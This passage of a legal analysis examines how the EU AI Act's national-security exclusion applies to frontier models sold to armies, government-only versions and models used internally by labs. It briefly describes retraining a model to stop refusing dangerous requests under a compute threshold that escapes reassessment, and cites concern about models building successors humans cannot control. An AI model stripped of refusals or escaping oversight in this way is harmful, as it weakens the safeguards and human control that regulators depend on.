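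It is less certain that the authorities would have to tell him they had used AI. They could argue that this would reveal what the service can do. He might not need to know if officers had confirmed every fact independently. But if the case still depended on the model, he would have good reason to ask how often it is wrong, and he could ask only if he knew about it. The judge, at least, should know that a model was involved and have its error rates, because *ZZ* requires the court to examine all the evidence and consider how far secrecy weakens it.

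## Which frontier AI systems fall outside the rules

The security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems, but the Act regulates the models inside them separately. A general-purpose AI model is the trained core that can write, code or analyse images, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with access to an organisation's files. If an army uses a chatbot only to plan operations, that use falls outside the Act. The company that made the underlying model may still have duties, because the exclusion does not mention models.

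For frontier systems, the duties on models may matter more than the rules on systems. The high-risk requirements depend on a system's purpose, while the duties meant to address dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, apply to the model regardless of who the customer is.

### What the makers of models have to do

The duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even a company based outside the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must document how it built the model, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

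Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply since 2 August 2026, though those with models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

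The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways of placing a model on the market, including offering it online, publishing it for download and copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. The list makes no exception for military customers, so installing a model on a defence ministry's servers appears to count as placing it on the market. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

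Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to models and not to systems. Companies that follow it are still expected to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build their models into.

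### Whether the exclusion covers models too

The best argument that models stay within the Act is the wording of Article 2. The legislators wrote "AI systems or AI models" in the two paragraphs that exclude research but only "AI systems" in the paragraph on security, presumably for a reason. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

A government has some good arguments that the exemption covers models as well as systems. Article 2(3) also excludes "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the whole Act, which could include models. The omission of models from the security wording may be an oversight, because most of that wording was already in the Council's 2022 text and the negotiators settled the rules on models later. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system from every rule in the Act but still require its supplier to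 send Brussels a risk assessment of the model inside it.

These replies are weak for a model also sold to the public, because selling it is ordinary commercial activity, which the EU plainly regulates. They are much stronger for a model that only armies can buy.

The European Commission has not clearly settled whether the security exemption covers AI models as well as AI systems. Its *Scope and objectives* applies the research exemption to any "AI system or model" before its release, but applies the security exemption only to AI systems. The same page describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for security purposes, which is inaccurate because the exemption depends on sale and use, not design.

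### A public model that a defence ministry also buys

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that also sells its models to businesses and the public. The agreement covers models, software and services, which will run on infrastructure under French control. The armed forces can use it, as can public bodies under the ministry, including the naval hydrographic service, which also makes charts for civilian ships.

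All of the duties on models still apply in this situation. If Mistral has placed a model on the EU market, a sale to the army does not take it off. The company must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places Mistral below California's threshold for frontier models. But that threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a model can fall below it and still have systemic risk under the AI Act.

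The security exclusion exempts the ministry's military use from the Act. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to check whether an officer may rely on the model's summary of intercepted messages, or whether a tool built on the model uses a banned technique. The Act would apply when the hydrographic service uses the same software for civilian charts, because that use is not exclusively military, although drawing charts may not trigger many of its requirements.

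The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may learn something about the military work. Under the code, a company updates its report on a model if a material change in how the model is used has undermined the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company must send the AI Office the report without redactions, except those "required by national security laws" that bind the company.

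A ministry's preference for secrecy or an ordinary confidentiality clause would not be enough to trigger this exception. The exception also covers non-European laws, so an American company could rely on American secrecy rules.

The code is stricter about incidents. If a model contributed to somebody's death, the company has ten days from learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report, and it may redact only what other EU law requires. If the death occurred during a classified operation, a supplier that learned of it might have to choose between following the code and obeying its own country's secrecy law. The ministry could argue that the reporting duty does not cover military operations. In most cases this conflict would probably never arise, because nobody would tell the supplier what had happened.

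### A version for governments only

American companies already make special versions of their AI systems for security agencies. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic said these models refuse fewer requests involving classified material and went through the same safety testing as its other models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, which US agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud. Later that year it offered custom models for national security on a limited basis. Google's Gemini for Government followed in August 2025, and the Pentagon made it the first product on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff.

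These products differ in a way that matters for the AI Act. Some mainly run an existing model in a more secure environment, which changes the system around the model. Claude Gov and OpenAI's custom models also change how the model behaves.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does after a model's first large training run, including later training for a particular customer, as part of that model's lifecycle. Even a change in behaviour therefore does not usually create a new model. If a company sold a European ministry a version that refuses fewer requests, the company's existing duties would extend to that version. The company would have to consider, for example, whether weaker refusals made the model more useful for designing a cyberattack.

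A version that only US agencies can use is harder to bring under the Act. The provider must assess systemic risks at EU level, and it could argue that a model on a classified American network poses none. The Commission could reply that a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere, but it would still find it very hard to check how well an American military server protects the model. This gap comes from the limits of the EU's territory and would remain even if the Act had no security exclusion.

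The result also changes if the ministry alters the model itself. Under the guidelines, an organisation that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the modified version only if the change used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. The ministry could use a tiny fraction of that to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and no one would then have to give the AI Office a new assessment of the altered version.

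The one-third test benefits a bank or a hospital in the same way as a defence ministry. The Commission adds that control of the model's weights may also matter. If the ministry trains the model through the supplier's online service, the supplier still holds the weights and may remain responsible for the change. If the ministry trains its own copy, it is much clearer that the supplier is not responsible.

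### A model trained only for defence

Mistral and the German defence company Helsing announced in February 2025 that they would develop AI models for military platforms. The models would combine vision, language and action, so a drone, for instance, could interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operator. Whether the Act imposes duties for such a model depends first on how general the model is.

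The Commission does not count a model as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, however much computing power went into it. Its examples include models that only transcribe speech or predict the weather. A model that can only steer drones would probably fall outside the duties on general-purpose models for the same reason. A system built on that model would separately fall under the security exclusion if the company sold it only to armies.

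Suppose instead that a company trains a model from scratch that can do almost anything a commercial chatbot can, and sells it only to European armies. All the model duties apply if Article 2(3) is read literally, because the company has supplied a general-purpose model commercially in the EU, but none apply on the governments' reading. The unsettled meaning of the exclusion matters more here than in the other three situations.

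A provider can ask the European Commission to accept that its model poses no systemic risk, but keeping the model on a secure military network would not be enough. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because the capabilities that create the risk remain. The provider would have a stronger case if it argued that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

A ministry that trains its own model is in a safer legal position because it supplies nothing commercially. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider puts it into service in the provider's own system. But military systems are outside the Act, so it would be strange if using a model in one brought the model under the Act. The market test therefore probably exempts the ministry without relying on its security purpose.

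Foreign models can also reach European armies through intermediaries. If an American developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a contractor builds it into a system sold there, the Commission regards the contractor as the model's provider. That rule works for an ordinary office product, but whether it applies to a system sold only to armies depends on the disputed scope of Article 2(3).

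### A model that stays inside the laboratory

AI companies often use their best models internally before they release them. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, is especially concerned with models that help to build their successors, because humans may lose the ability to understand or control those successors. The security exclusion is irrelevant to most internal use. Whether the Act covers such use depends on the market test and the research exclusions.

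Pistillo concludes that the duties on models can apply to internal use. A company can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union", even with no outside customer. A model that writes research code needs access to files, computers and other tools, and that access makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that puts such a system into service has also placed its own model on the market.

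The first serious objection is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and a recital cannot override that definition. The second is that Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, although its sentence about systemic-risk models suggests that this exemption does not cover them.

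The European Commission accepts part of Pistillo's conclusion. Under its guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if what the company supplies to outside customers depends on that use, or if that use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer accounts in Dublin would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that designs the company's next model would.

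Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so its scope depends on what counts as scientific research. Pistillo compares the AI Act with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing products. By this analogy, a small model trained to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but a frontier model that speeds up the development of a commercial product would not.

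The GDPR's preamble, by contrast, favours a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Pistillo's comparison fits the AI Act better, because the Act's preamble treats product-oriented research separately. But the comparison is with rules that regulate chemicals by the tonne, and a court might not find it very helpful for software.

Even if Pistillo is right, an American laboratory may fall outside the Act because of where it uses its model. A company that uses an unreleased model only in California, and does not use its output in Europe, has little connection with the EU market. This changes if staff in a European office use the model or the research it produces.

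A model that the company intends to release gets some scrutiny before release. The Commission expects the company to notify it within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training starts. Under the code, the company runs lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release. But Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission gave no significant explanation of how the duties apply during development. A company that never intends to release its model may have nothing to report.

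An intelligence service could become the first outside user of such a model. If the service is European and the laboratory supplies the model commercially, the model has probably reached the market, so the research exclusions would no longer cover it and the laboratory would have to rely on the security exclusion. If the service is American, the model may stay outside the Act as long as the laboratory withholds it from Europe.

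The table separates the effects of the security exclusion from the other causes.

| Situation | Duties on the model | Rules on the system | Main cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model that a defence ministry also buys | Apply | Do not apply to the ministry's military use | Security exclusion |
| A government-only version made by the same company | Apply if the company supplies it in the EU | Do not apply if the company sells it only for security work | Security exclusion in the EU, territorial limits elsewhere |
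| A general-purpose model trained solely for defence | Disputed if a company sells it in the EU, probably none if a ministry trains its own | Do not apply | Security exclusion for the company, market test for the ministry |
| An unreleased model used inside a laboratory | Disputed | Disputed, but do not apply to purely scientific research | Market test, research exclusions and territorial limits |

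### Do separate security products pay?

The security exclusion applies only to systems sold or used "exclusively" for security, which gives suppliers a reason to split their products. For example, a company that sells a facial recognition program to both police and intelligence services could offer the intelligence services a separate version that avoids the high-risk requirements. Those requirements will not apply to most such uses until December 2027, so splitting products has little benefit for now.

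A company that sells a general assistant has less to gain from a national security exemption. Most uses of an assistant are not high-risk, and the duties on the underlying model still apply if the company also sells that model to the public. To have any chance of avoiding those duties, the company would need to train a separate model from scratch, which would normally cost far more than complying.

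Schwab and colleagues report a similar disagreement about whether companies will follow EU rules outside the EU. One side argues that complying separately for the EU is cheap, because a company can keep the same model and prepare fuller documents for European customers. The other side replies that the code's safety measures work on the model itself, so customising them for each market is expensive.

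Both arguments apply to military customers, but to different parts of the work. Suppliers can easily separate the paperwork for military and civilian customers, but repeating the first large training run is expensive, so they keep one basic model. Safeguards are harder to separate than paperwork but easier than the training run, since a company can retrain an existing model to refuse less at a modest cost, as Claude Gov shows. Cost may therefore keep armies and the public on the same basic model without keeping them on the same safeguards.

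The American government versions are poor evidence that the word "exclusively" encourages companies to make separate products, because the companies made them for US agencies, which need classified networks and approved clouds whatever the EU does. France's agreement with Mistral somewhat supports the opposite view, that a European army will often buy what the supplier already sells.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

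A supplier can also limit military use through its own terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

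The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

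Understandably, a government does not want a supplier to be able to change or withdraw a model that its army depends on during a war. But EU rules require the supplier to monitor the model after release, investigate incidents and add safeguards when new risks appear. These duties become much harder to perform if a ministry cuts the supplier off for security reasons.

European governments with the same concern could run models on their own servers, modify them or train their own. Each step gives the government more control and leaves the AI Office with less to supervise.

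The AI Act would not have settled the dispute, because it neither forbids a European ministry to use a model for autonomous weapons nor protects a supplier that objects. If an EU government excluded a supplier for objecting, the supplier might have an argument under procurement law. Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion on Huawei equipment in Estonia suggests that a general suspicion would not be enough to justify the exclusion, though she left the assessment of danger mainly to national authorities.

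Suppliers of open models have less freedom to restrict how their models are used. Developers of smaller models can avoid some documentation duties by publishing the models under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission lets such a licence restrict dangerous uses, but the terms must be specific, proportionate and fair to different groups of users. A ban on use in weapons that choose their own targets might meet this test, but a ban on every military customer probably would not.

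### Similar exclusions in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also excludes AI that is solely for national defence or national security, in wording close to the EU's. California's 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, has a narrower exemption. Developers may remove information from the documents they publish to protect US national security, but their other duties remain. Pistillo notes that the Californian law also expressly covers catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which the AI Act does not.

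In many countries, a security exclusion would have little effect because few binding AI rules exist. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.
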